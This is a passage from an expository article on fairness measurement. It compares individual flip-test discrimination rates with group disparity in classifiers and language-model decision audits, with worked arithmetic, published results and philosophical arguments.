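| Number of groups | Any difference, approval rate 0.5 | Any difference, approval rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 65.1% |

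The same thing happens with scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4 and reported it as substantial disparity. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six values with two.

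The simplest way to correct the comparison for decisions is to submit the same text, with the same name, six times and count how often the six decisions are not all the same. For scores, *AgentFairBench* uses the variation between repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores would be by chance, allowing for some profiles varying more than others. The spread was above chance in 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt under the faulty comparison, and in 10 under the corrected one.

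A second check tests whether some groups consistently score higher than others. It shuffles the six group labels within each profile many times and measures how far apart the group averages are after each shuffle. If the real averages are further apart than the averages from almost all the shuffles, the names probably affect the scores. The check has to use group averages because shuffling labels within a profile never changes the profile's highest or lowest score.

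The benchmark applied both checks to 7,909 decisions. Four models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B) judged invented job applicants, borrowers and patients under names that signalled white, Black or Hispanic men or women. The analysis covered 34 combinations of model, task and prompt:

- Compared with a white man's name, any other group's name changed at most 20.8% of decisions in a combination. That maximum came from Claude Haiku in hiring.
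- Where the model's variation allowed a reliable comparison, the typical spread among the six scores was 0.88 times what chance would produce. Only two combinations were clearly above chance, and neither had a consistent order among the groups.
- Four combinations, all in hiring, had a consistent order. White men's names received the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

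The white men's disadvantage is small and was measured with five names per group. Volunteers also rated white men's names among the harder ones to pronounce, which might explain part of the disadvantage. The direction isn't settled in other work either. *AgentFairBench* cites an audit of about 361,000 résumés that found disparities in varying directions. The lack of differences in lending and triage is stronger evidence against large effects than against moderate ones, because each had only 12 profiles.

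*AgentFairBench* and *Instability Floors* have the same lead authors, Rohith Reddy Bellibatlu and Manpreet Singh, so the measurements in one do not independently confirm those in the other. This overlap doesn't affect the two formulas, because anyone can check the algebra.

### An audit of emergency triage

Young and Matthews worked independently of that group and used 9,346 pairs, far more than either paper did. They based the cases on records from a Boston hospital and added invented first names, because the records contain none. Five models, all run at temperature 0, rated each case's urgency from 1 to 5, and any change in rating counted as a flip.

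In one version of the test, called "blind", Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced gendered pronouns with "they". The two texts in each pair should then be identical, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If they are, the blind flip rate measures how often two runs on the same text give different decisions.

| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flips against women for each flip against men | Flip rate, blind |
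|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |

Young and Matthews set a 5% threshold before the test and treated anything above it as more than chance. By that standard, all five models are sensitive to gender. A fixed threshold is risky when models' rates of disagreement differ this much. On the reading above, chance could explain nearly all the flips from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. The blind rates are only a rough guide, because removing the age also makes the cases harder to judge, which may be why Nemotron's rate rose.

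Young and Matthews measured the disagreement directly for one model, Gemini, which gave different answers in 2 of 499 repeated cases (0.4%). Its 11.7% rate in the main test is therefore very unlikely to be chance. However, they ran the repeated cases on a different hosting service from the main test.

DeepSeek's results show why the direction of the flips matters. Its flip rate is about the same with and without the patient's details, but 8.2% of all pairs flipped against the woman and 3.8% against the man. This net shift of 4.4 points is too large to be due to chance. The nearly unchanged flip rate fits the formula, because a 4.4-point shift spread evenly over all patients would add only about 0.2 points to the rate. The effect was strongest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men.

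Nemotron's decisions flipped nearly four times as often as DeepSeek's, but almost equally in both directions (21.0% against women and 22.8% against men), for a net shift of only 1.8 points. Ranking the models by flip rate would make Nemotron look much worse than DeepSeek, although DeepSeek is the one that clearly disadvantages women.

Asking models to reason step by step raised the flip rates of four of them to between 47% and 64%. Telling models to ignore demographics raised Mistral's rate to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's to 38.1%. Without repeated runs of the same text, it is unclear how much of these increases comes from a stronger response to gender and how much from less stable answers.

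### Flips caused by the edit itself

Giving a model the same text repeatedly measures only one kind of noise. A model may also change its decision because the wording changed, regardless of what the new words mean. When Young and Matthews replaced a patient's name with another of the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its decisions.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the effect of each swap with that of a harmless rewording. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions that described patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is too small to show that the model responds to gender in particular.

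The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on one question about patient care, flips rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the amount of change in each case. They then repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant. All five concerned a more colourful writing style rather than gender.

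In the same experiment, altering patients' characteristics produced more change than rerunning the same prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it produced no more change than paraphrasing the prompt. A tester who controlled only for repeated runs could have mistaken sensitivity to wording for sensitivity to patients' characteristics.

Yang and colleagues also tested two Llama models on a set of 70 high-stakes decisions that had shown bias in Claude 2.0. None of the 14 comparisons between demographic groups differed significantly from the paraphrases.

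These results don't prove that the models treat groups equally. The patient-care study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning raises the baseline and hides real effects. Flip rates are also insensitive to small shifts in a model's probabilities. In a test on professional biographies, changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of a model choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, when typical values varied by 15 to 20. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities, but many hosted models don't provide them.

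A paraphrase baseline also measures something different from a flip test, namely whether gender matters more than wording. If a model would refuse an applicant under one name and accept them under another, the decision is arbitrary even if a trivial rewording would also have changed it. Flips that are no more frequent than with paraphrases can also go mostly against one group, as DeepSeek's did in triage.

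*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports an audit of 11 models on ten kinds of decision, including hiring, lending and sentencing. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average, or about 24 of 1,100. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.0% for Qwen3-32B, but with about 100 pairs per model, most of these differences could be due to chance. The paper also cites an audit of software that checks the quality of call-centre conversations, which found flip rates of 5.4% to 13% across 18 models.

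For comparison, Basu and Chakraborty made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and the decision flipped in about 5% of them. They conclude that the models' demographic safeguards are broadly effective. But name swaps flipped decisions less than half as often as these trivial edits, which should not happen if the cases were equally hard to decide, so the control cases were probably harder. Making the trivial edits to the same cases as the name swaps would give a fairer baseline.

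Other details mattered more than names. Changing the prestige of a source or qualification, for example by replacing an MIT degree with one from a state university, altered 5.8% of decisions overall and 10.9% of hiring decisions. A university can be a proxy for class or race, so a test that swaps only names may miss some of the discrimination in a hiring system.

Basu and Chakraborty also had the model extract the relevant facts into a form and let a fixed rule decide. Across all types of swap, this cut Kimi-K2.5's flip rate from 5.5% to zero in 473 cases, but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%. The rule always gives the same decision for the same form, so the remaining flips must come from differences in how the model fills it in.

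## How the rate relates arithmetically to group disparity

When both groups have the same profiles, the individual discrimination rate is the sum of the flip rates in the two directions, and group disparity is the difference between them. This is how Nemotron could flip far more often than DeepSeek in the triage audit but have a smaller net shift. When the profiles differ, as they do among real applicants, the disparity also includes a part that a flip test cannot detect.

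### Every profile under both values

Suppose a tester submits every profile twice, once marked as group A and once as group B. Let w be the share of profiles that the classifier approves both times, u the share it approves only as A, and v the share it approves only as B. Then

approval rate as A = w + u,

approval rate as B = w + v,

group disparity = (w + u) − (w + v) = u − v,

individual discrimination rate = u + v.

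Neither u nor v can be negative, so the gap cannot exceed the rate. The gap equals the rate only if all flips go in the same direction. For the 100 loan profiles, u is 12% and v is 8%, which gives a gap of 4 points and a rate of 20%.

The individual discrimination rate and the gap in approval rates together determine the share of profiles approved only as A, u = (rate + gap)/2, and the share approved only as B, v = (rate − gap)/2. The approval rates alone give a range for the individual discrimination rate. If a classifier approves 62% of profiles as A and 58% as B, the individual discrimination rate can be anywhere from 4% to 80%. At 4%, the classifier approves the same 58 of every 100 profiles under both marks and 4 more only as A. At 80%, the classifier approves 20 under both marks, 42 only as A and 38 only as B. The range is narrower when the classifier approves few profiles. With approval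 rates of 3% and 2%, the individual discrimination rate is at most 5%.

The bound also holds on average for a language model whose decisions vary between runs. If the model approves a profile with probability p under one name and q under the other, the expected flip rate, p + q − 2pq, is at least the difference between p and q. Random variation adds flips in both directions, so it can raise the rate without changing the expected gap.

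### Flips that cancel

If u and v are both 10%, the classifier approves 60% of the profiles under each mark. The gap is zero, but the rate is still 20%. Galhotra and colleagues make the same point about a loan program that favours one race on one application and the other race on another. In a small example in *Machine learning fairness notions*, two women each receive a different decision from the man who matches them. The differences go in opposite directions, so comparing acceptance rates does not reveal them.

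A tester can uncover some of this by comparing approval rates within types of profile. Suppose 70 of the 100 loan profiles have a high income and 30 have a low income.

| Profiles | Approved only as A | Approved only as B | Approval rate as A | Approval rate as B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with high income | 8 | 1 | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| 30 with low income | 4 | 7 | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
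| All 100 | 12 | 8 | 62% | 58% | +4 points |

The classifier favours A by 10 points among high earners and B by 10 points among low earners. These gaps partly cancel, so the overall gap is 4 points. If the tester ignores the signs, the average gap across the two income types is 10 points. Dividing people into finer types can raise this average further. When every type is a single profile, each gap is either 0 or 100 points, and the average is 20 points, the same as the individual discrimination rate. The rate is therefore the average size of the gap per profile, and the group disparity is the average of the same gaps with their signs kept.

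Cancellation can also be deliberate. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, so the group disparity is zero, but picks likely buyers from one group and very unlikely buyers from the other.

### The bound with several attribute values

In Themis, the group discrimination score is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest, even when there are more than two groups. If a program gives loans to 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, the score is 42%. Galhotra and colleagues state in Theorem 4.3 that this score never exceeds the causal discrimination score, their per-input rate.

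Their published proof is brief. It treats a group score of θ as meaning that a share θ of inputs changes decision, which is exact only if no flips go the other way. A fuller proof takes five steps:

1. Let a be the value with the highest approval rate and b the value with the lowest. The group score is p(a) − p(b).
2. In the full input space, every profile occurs once with each value. So p(a) and p(b) are shares of the same set of profiles.
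3. By the algebra above, p(a) − p(b) is the share of profiles approved only as a, minus the share approved only as b, when the tester compares these two values. The share approved as a and refused as b is therefore at least p(a) − p(b).
4. Each of these profiles has one value that leads to approval and another that leads to refusal. Whatever value an input with that profile has, some other value gives the opposite decision, so all inputs with that profile are discriminatory.
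5. Every profile contributes the same number of inputs, so the share of discriminatory inputs is at least p(a) − p(b).

The proof also covers sets of protected attributes if each combination, such as "Black woman", counts as one value. This result saves Themis some work, because if the group score for a set of attributes reaches the tester's threshold, the causal score must reach it too.

The bound does not hold for the per-pair rate. If a classifier approves everyone of four recorded races and refuses everyone of the fifth, the group score is 100% but the per-pair rate is only 40%. The flip rate between any two groups is still at least the gap between their approval rates, so a tester who reports pairwise rates should include the pair of groups with the highest and lowest approval rates. *AgentFairBench* partly does this by comparing each group with the group that has the highest selection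 rate, as well as with white men.

### Why the bound fails among real applicants

Step 2 of the proof fails for a real population, because the two approval rates then describe different sets of profiles. The gap can exceed the rate, and it can also be much smaller than the net effect of the flips. Verma and Rubin's 8.8% rate and six-point gap in the German credit data happen to satisfy the bound, but they don't determine u and v, because the men and women in the data had different profiles.

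Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe an extreme case. A company hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else. In their imagined society, education makes people so much less religious that the company hires all the non-believers and none of the believers, a gap of 100 percentage points in hiring rates. But changing only the religion on an application changes no decision, so the individual discrimination rate is zero.

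They also simulate the reverse. The two groups' outcomes differed by less than one point, but changing only the protected attribute shifted the probability of the outcome by 81 points in one group, so at least 81% of that group's decisions would flip. The protected attribute also caused differences in the other attributes, which almost exactly offset the flips. So the gap among real people can be zero because flips cancel one another, or because differences between the groups' profiles cancel the flips.

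### Splitting the gap into flips and profile mix

A tester who can run the classifier can separate the effect of flips from the effect of different profiles. Suppose group A's people have the 100 loan profiles, and the classifier approves 62% of them. The tester changes the mark on their records to B, and the approval rate falls to 58%. The real members of group B get approval 33% of the time. Then

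gap = (A's people as A − A's people as B) + (A's people as B − B's people as B)

29 = (62 − 58) + (58 − 33) = 4 + 25.

The 4 points are the flip part, which is u − v among group A's records. The 25 points are the mix part, which is the difference in approval rate between two sets of people under the same mark. In this example, the mix part comes from income. If 70% of group A and 7.5% of group B have a high income, and the classifier treats members of B as in the table above, it approves 0.075 × 70% + 0.925 × 30% = 33% of group B.

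The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa split differences between two rates in a similar way in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied the idea to wages in 1973. Economists call the mix part "explained" and the remainder "unexplained". They have to use a regression to estimate what women would earn under men's pay rules, and the unexplained part may reflect skills or other attributes missing from the data. Someone testing a classifier doesn't need a regression, because running the classifier on the flipped records gives the flip part exactly for those records. Unrecorded attributes cannot affect the flip part because the classifier never receives them.

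### The result depends on whose records the tester flips

The calculation above starts from group A's people. The tester could instead start from group B's people and change their recorded group to A. With the approval rates in the income table, the classifier would then approve 0.075 × 80% + 0.925 × 20% = 24.5% of them.

| Records flipped | Flip part | Mix part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 62 − 58 = 4 | 58 − 33 = 25 | 29 |
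| Group B's | 24.5 − 33 = −8.5 | 62 − 24.5 = 37.5 | 29 |

The flip part has opposite signs in the two groups. Among group A's people, the classifier favours the A mark, because most of them have high incomes. Among group B's people, it favours the B mark, because most of them have low incomes. Both calculations are correct, so reporting only one would mislead. The individual discrimination rate also differs: if the profiles within each income type are equally common in both groups, the mark decides the outcome for 20% of group A and about 35% of group B.

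Such reversals also occur in real data, including deaths among intensive care patients (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026, *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*). In one subset of patients, whose heart rates were moderately high on admission, mortality was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, they accounted for −0.7 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Only the first result would give a doctor cause to look for reasons why men arrive sicker.

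Quintero and colleagues found that the sign of at least one part depended on the reference group in 27 of 139 subsets of the data with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. The reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2 and 19 subsets, respectively, but more complex models clearly did not remove the problem. They advise analysts to always report both directions.

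Statisticians have proposed several compromises. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists, besides the two groups themselves, a simple average, an average weighted by group size, and a regression on both groups together. An average would give the loan classifier a flip part of −2.25 points, which hides that each group does better under its own mark.

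### What the profile mix contains

The 25 points of the mix part can have different causes. If belonging to group B has limited people's job histories, part of the mix is itself a consequence of group membership. Other differences may come from a common cause, such as the region where people grew up, or from chance. Zhang and Bareinboim separate these with a causal model:

- The direct effect is the change in approval when only the protected attribute changes. For a classifier, this is the average signed flip.
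- The indirect effect runs through attributes that the protected attribute influences.
- The spurious effect comes from attributes that are related to group membership without being caused by it.

Suppose a causal model predicts that 45% of group A's people would be approved if they had belonged to group B and had the job histories that would have followed. The drop from 58% to 45% is an indirect effect of 13 points, and the drop from 45% to 33% is a spurious effect of 12 points. The full gap is then 29 = 4 + 13 + 12. The 4 comes from running the classifier, but the 13 and 12 are only as reliable as the causal model.

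The same is true of the whole split when the outcome comes from society rather than a program. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reports a gap of about 19 points between women and men in the probability of a low income in census data, and attributes about 16 of them to a direct effect of gender. Nobody can rerun a person's career with a different gender, so this estimate depends on the assumed causal diagram, and attributes missing from the data could account for some of the 16 points.

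Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, connect the parts with US discrimination law. They associate the direct effect with disparate treatment (using the protected attribute in the decision) and indirect forms of discrimination with disparate impact (harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral). The law may still allow an employer to use an attribute that the business needs. If it allows none of the three routes, each part must be zero, so the group disparity is also zero.

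### Classifiers that ignore the protected attribute

If a classifier never uses the protected attribute, the flip part is zero whichever group's records the tester flips, and the whole gap comes from profile mix. The gap can still be large. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. With the two groups above, it approves 70% of group A and 7.5% of group B. The individual discrimination rate is zero, but the gap is 62.5 points.

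Income is a proxy for group membership here. Real lenders use many attributes that can be proxies. Popoola and Sheppard mention postcodes, employment sectors with few women or few men, and education, which tracks social class.

The same arithmetic limits what the lender can do about the gap. It could rely less on income, which shrinks the mix part but may make its predictions less accurate. Or it could keep its income rule for group A and approve more low earners from group B. Closing the gap completely this way would mean approving another 62.5% of group B, all of them people it would refuse as members of A, so the individual discrimination rate in group B would be 62.5%. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this kind of unequal treatment treatment disparity and the gap impact disparity, and note that deliberately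 treating groups differently can equalise the impact.

### When similar treatment brings groups together

The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues requires a classifier to treat two people no more differently than the distance between them allows. They showed that whether this leads to similar approval rates for two groups depends on the earthmover (Wasserstein) distance between the groups.

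The name comes from picturing one group's distribution as piles of earth that someone has to reshape into the other's. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the distance, and the earthmover distance is the lowest possible total cost. For example, suppose two groups, S and T, are spread over three credit bands:

| Credit band | Group S | Group T |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
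| High | 20% | 40% |

Turning S into T means moving 20% of the people from the low band to the high band. If the distance between these bands is 0.2, the average distance moved per person in the group is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Dwork and colleagues prove that a classifier that meets the condition can then have a gap of at most 4 percentage points.

The earthmover distance is the average distance within pairs when each member of S is matched with a member of T to make that average as small as possible. Under the condition, the approval probabilities within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is the average of these differences, so it cannot exceed the earthmover distance. When every profile is flipped, the two members of each pair are at distance zero, so the condition allows no difference in treatment and the gap must be zero.

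A classifier can reach the limit if no two people are more than 1 apart. With approval probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60% for the three bands, 47% of S and 51% of T get approval, a gap of exactly 4 points. (Dwork and colleagues prove this for the version of their condition that uses differences between probabilities. For the version based on ratios, the upper limit still holds, but they left open when a classifier can reach it.)

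If the distance between the low and high bands is 1 instead of 0.2, the earthmover distance rises to 0.2. A lender can then refuse everyone in the low band, approve half of the middle band and approve everyone in the high band. This approves 35% of S and 55% of T and still meets the condition. Nothing has changed except the distance metric, so the guarantee is only as well justified as the choice of metric.

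Dwork and colleagues also describe groups that are far apart. Scaled to 1,000 people, their example has 100 members of S and 900 of T. A distance based on something like credit scores divides everyone into two clusters that are far from each other:

| | Members of S | Members of T |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-score cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Higher-score cluster | 10 | 810 |

A lender advertises a good loan to the higher-score cluster and a worse loan to the other cluster. It treats everyone within a cluster alike, so it meets the condition. But 10% of S and 90% of T see the better offer, a gap of 80 percentage points. A lender that wanted to avoid S could replace the worse offer with a hostile message, which would drive away 90% of S and only 10% of T.

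Requiring equal rates as well as the Lipschitz condition doesn't solve this. Members of S in the lower cluster would have to see the good offer about as often as members of T do. The condition would then extend the same treatment to members of T in that cluster, and the lender would treat nearly everyone the same, whatever their credit score. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest relaxing the condition between the groups and keeping it within each group. Their method matches each member of S with a mix of members of T, as close to that person as equal rates allow, and gives the person the treatment that mix receives. On average, the remaining violations between the groups are no larger than the average distance between members of S and the members of T they are matched with.

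When the earthmover distance between groups is large, the condition no longer rules out a large gap in approval rates, but the gap can still be zero, as it is for a classifier that treats everyone the same. In practice, the conflict seems to grow with the distance. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test in which Zhou applied a method for equalising group outcomes to census income data. Individual fairness was more likely to suffer when a large distance came from a difference between the groups' averages than when it came from a difference in their spreads.

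## What the two measures find in practice, and the dispute over which to use

In published measurements, the two measures agree closely on some classifiers and differ widely on others. Either one can be more than ten times as large as the other.

### Themis on twenty classifiers

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 classifiers, 12 from earlier attempts to build fair classifiers and 8 standard models. They measured group disparity and the individual discrimination rate over the input space, for sex in all 20 and also for race in the 12 classifiers that used census data. Their results contain 31 complete pairs of scores.

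In 29 of the 31 pairs, the two scores are within two percentage points of each other. One reason is that many of the classifiers hardly use sex or race, and in 16 pairs both scores are below 1%. The table shows some of the other pairs.

| Classifier | Attribute tested | Group disparity | Individual discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to be fair by sex, census data | Sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
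| Same tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes classifier designed to be fair by race, census data | Sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression designed to be fair by race, census data | Sex | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Standard logistic regression, credit data | Sex | 3.94% | 2.41% |
| Standard logistic regression, census data | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The tree in the first row treats men and women almost equally as groups, but changing only the sex changes more than one decision in nine. Because sex has two values in the census data, the two scores also show that the tree favours one sex for about 5.9% of profiles and the other for about 5.4%.

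In seven of the 31 pairs, group disparity is higher than the individual discrimination rate, as in the third, fourth and fifth rows. This can't happen when both measures are computed exactly over the input space, so the excess probably comes from sampling error. The logistic regressions support this explanation. A plain logistic regression adds a fixed amount to the score for each sex or race, so changing from one sex or race to another can't help some applicants and hurt others. The two measures must therefore be equal when computed exactly. But the published values for these models differ by up to 2.8 points, and the three largest excesses all come from logistic regressions. The difference of almost 11 points for the decision tree is about four times the largest of these errors.

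### An audit of a hiring model and a recidivism model

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found the opposite pattern, with few flips and a large group disparity. Barach trained one logistic regression on census data, to stand in for hiring software that advances or rejects applicants, and another on the COMPAS data to rate defendants. Barach then set each test person's protected attributes to fixed baseline values, meant to be those of the privileged group, and reran the model. A changed decision counted as harmful if the person would have done better with the baseline values.

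| | COMPAS | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes changed | Race | Sex, race and age together |
| Decisions that changed | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| Harmful changes | 2.65% | 0.90% |
| Group disparity | 27.2 points | 17.0 points (sex), 8.7 points (race) |
| Impact ratio | 0.645 | 0.078 (sex), 0.386 (race) |
| Impact ratio after correcting every flip | 0.703 | 0.449 (sex), 0.582 (race) |

The impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the privileged group's rate. For COMPAS, the published figures imply that the model gave a favourable rating to about 77% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. If the Black defendants' records listed them as white, about 54% would get a favourable rating. Race itself accounts for about 4.4 points of the 27.2-point gap. The other 22.8 points come from differences in other attributes, such as age and the number of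 earlier offences.

The 2.7% also understates how often race affects this model's decisions, because white defendants already had the baseline value and their decisions could not change. Among Black defendants alone, about 4.5% of decisions changed. A full flip test would also have changed the white defendants' race to Black.

The census figures are harder to interpret. Of the 8.0% of decisions that changed, only 0.9 points were harmful, so 7.1% of people advanced with their own attributes but not with the baseline values. The model advanced 12.8% of people in total. Giving everyone the baseline values would cut that share to about 6.6%, which makes no sense if all three values are favourable. The likely cause is age. The baseline seems to be under 40, but people over 40 tend to earn more in these data. The advantage the model gives older people would then hide some of the harm from sex and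 race, so 0.9% probably underestimates that harm. Changing one attribute at a time would have avoided this problem.

Barach also claims that the changes in individual scores add up to the group disparity. In the COMPAS test, changing race altered Black defendants' scores by an average of 1.21 points on a 100-point scale, while the group disparity was 27.2 points. The individual changes therefore match the disparity's direction but not its size.

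### Correlations between fairness metrics

*Fair Enough* (2021) compares 30 fairness metrics on seven datasets, using ordinary logistic regression and two methods for reducing bias. It groups metrics whose values are correlated. The 26 metrics that describe a classifier's decisions formed seven groups, and the metrics often gave conflicting results about whether a model was biased.

The 26 metrics include group disparity but not the individual discrimination rate. Software can calculate all 26 from a table of decisions and recorded outcomes, whereas a flip test requires running the classifier again. A developer who relies only on such metrics would miss flips that cancel each other out. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, the source of the definitions, treats a difference between groups of up to 10 percentage points as fair. The decision tree with a flip rate of 11.27% is well within that limit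 because its disparity is 0.52%.

### Whether repairing one measure improves the other

Repairs that reduce flips often do little to reduce group disparity. Xiao and colleagues retrained classifiers on the discriminatory inputs they had found with LIMI. On average, retraining reduced the individual discrimination rate by 46% on random inputs and 33% on original records, but reduced group disparity by only 10%. We would expect this if the retrained classifiers relied less on the protected attribute but still used its proxies.

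Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found a case in which fewer flips came with a larger gap between groups. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and made pairs by using an image-editing model to change each person's apparent sex. Five people checked the edits, and 230 edited photographs passed.

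Their group measure was the equalized odds gap. It compares the classifier's answers for men and women with the same true label, such as blond men and blond women, and takes the largest difference.

| Training method | Answers that changed with sex | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 95.53% |
| Adding edited photographs to the training data | 4.65% | 44.71 points | 95.41% |
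| Penalising different answers for the two versions | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 94.10% |
| SenSeI, a method for individual fairness | 8.00% | 52.32 points | 95.33% |
| LASSI, another method for individual fairness | 9.69% | 31.79 points | 91.07% |

The penalty removed three quarters of the flips but widened the gap by four points. LASSI narrowed the gap by 15 points and had hardly any effect on flips.

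Jung and colleagues explain this with attributes such as hair length, which is related to sex in the photographs but does not result from the features they edited, such as beards and jawlines. The edited photograph of a long-haired woman shows a long-haired man. A classifier that associates long hair with being blond gives both versions the same answer, so it passes the flip test, but it still treats men and women differently as groups. Jung and colleagues prove that when a classifier has no flips, its reliance on such attributes limits how large its equalized odds gap can be. They also propose a training method that reduces this reliance and report that it improves both measures.

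Repairs aimed at groups have a different weakness. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports tests of eight bias-reduction methods on tables of personal data. All eight narrowed the gap between groups by lowering the privileged group's rate of favourable decisions and raising the other group's. The privileged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31% to 63% of the tasks, depending on the method. These results don't show whether the methods added flips. A method that makes the classifier rely less on proxies need not add any, but one that applies a different cutoff to each group does.

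A classifier designed to be fair on one attribute can also discriminate severely on another. In the Themis results, the decision tree designed to be fair by sex had an individual discrimination rate of 38% for race, and the naive Bayes classifier designed to be fair by race had one of 35% for sex. None of the eight standard models scored above 4% on either measure. Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the classifiers designed to be fair did better.

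### Whether the two measures conflict in principle

Supporters of the individual discrimination rate can point to the decision tree, where group disparity hides flips in opposite directions. Supporters of group disparity can point to the COMPAS model, where most of the gap comes from attributes that a flip test leaves unchanged. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that such disputes are mostly about society, not measurement.

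Binns's main example is a college that considers applicants' scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. Members of group A have lower scores on average than members of group B. If the college believes that group A's disadvantages cost its members 100 points, it can treat an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. If it believes that the difference reflects personal choices, it can compare the raw scores. Each belief has a matching measure of both kinds:

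| Belief about the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects personal choices | Similarity based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It reflects unjust structures | Similarity based on adjusted scores | Equal shares of favourable decisions |

Equal calibration means that a predicted probability is equally accurate for each group. For example, among applicants given a 70% chance of graduating, the same share should graduate in both groups. On this account, the usual conflict comes from comparing an individual measure from the first row with a group measure from the second.

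The flip test belongs in the first row because it leaves every other attribute as recorded. Suppose the college adds 100 points to each A applicant's score and admits everyone with at least 1550. An applicant with a raw score between 1450 and 1540 would be admitted as a member of A but not as a member of B. The flip test counts each of these applicants as a case of discrimination, but under the adjusted measure of similarity there is no discrimination.

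This account fits the COMPAS results well. No calculation can decide whether the 22.8 points from age, earlier offences and other attributes are unfair, because that depends on why Black and white defendants have different records. The account fits the decision tree less well, because neither belief about society would justify favouring men on 5.9% of profiles and women on 5.4% with no stated reason. The two measures disagree about the tree only because the flips that favour men and those that favour women nearly cancel out.

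Binns also questions whether individual measures treat people as individuals. Two applicants with the same recorded attributes always get the same decision, even if one has circumstances that the records omit. In that sense, an individual measure also treats people as members of a group, everyone with the same recorded attributes.

### Whether similar treatment defines fairness

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts individual measures as one tool among several but rejects the claim that treating similar people similarly is what fairness means. Fleisher makes four objections:

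- Similar treatment can be unfair to everyone. A college that rejects all applicants treats them alike, but capable applicants can still complain.
- People who judge similarity may share the same prejudices. Averaging many judgments removes random mistakes but not a bias that most of the judges have.
- Deciding who is similar requires a moral judgment about which attributes should count, so similarity cannot be the source of that judgment.
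- Some values cannot be measured on one scale. If neither of two very different applicants is clearly better, and a small improvement to one of them does not settle the choice, a single number for the distance between them would be misleading.

The first objection applies equally to group disparity, which is also zero when a college rejects everyone. The second and fourth are weaker against the flip test than against a learned distance, because the test compares only identical profiles and needs no judges.

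The third objection does apply to the flip test, as a pair of Fleisher's examples shows. One university's software has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Another's adds points to Black applicants' scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Fleisher considers the first unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair. A flip test finds discrimination in both, and Fleisher notes that a rule of this kind can't count corrective measures as fair. Group disparity distinguishes the two cases if white applicants start with the higher admission rate, because the first policy widens the gap and the second narrows it.

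### Whether group criteria can do the same job

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that group criteria are the more promising tool. Eva criticizes the Lipschitz condition, which requires a measure of distance between people. If the distance is based on the attributes that best predict the outcome, it depends on the predictive model used. Many equally accurate models may rely on different attributes, and the condition gives no basis for choosing among them. The chosen model could also be unfair.

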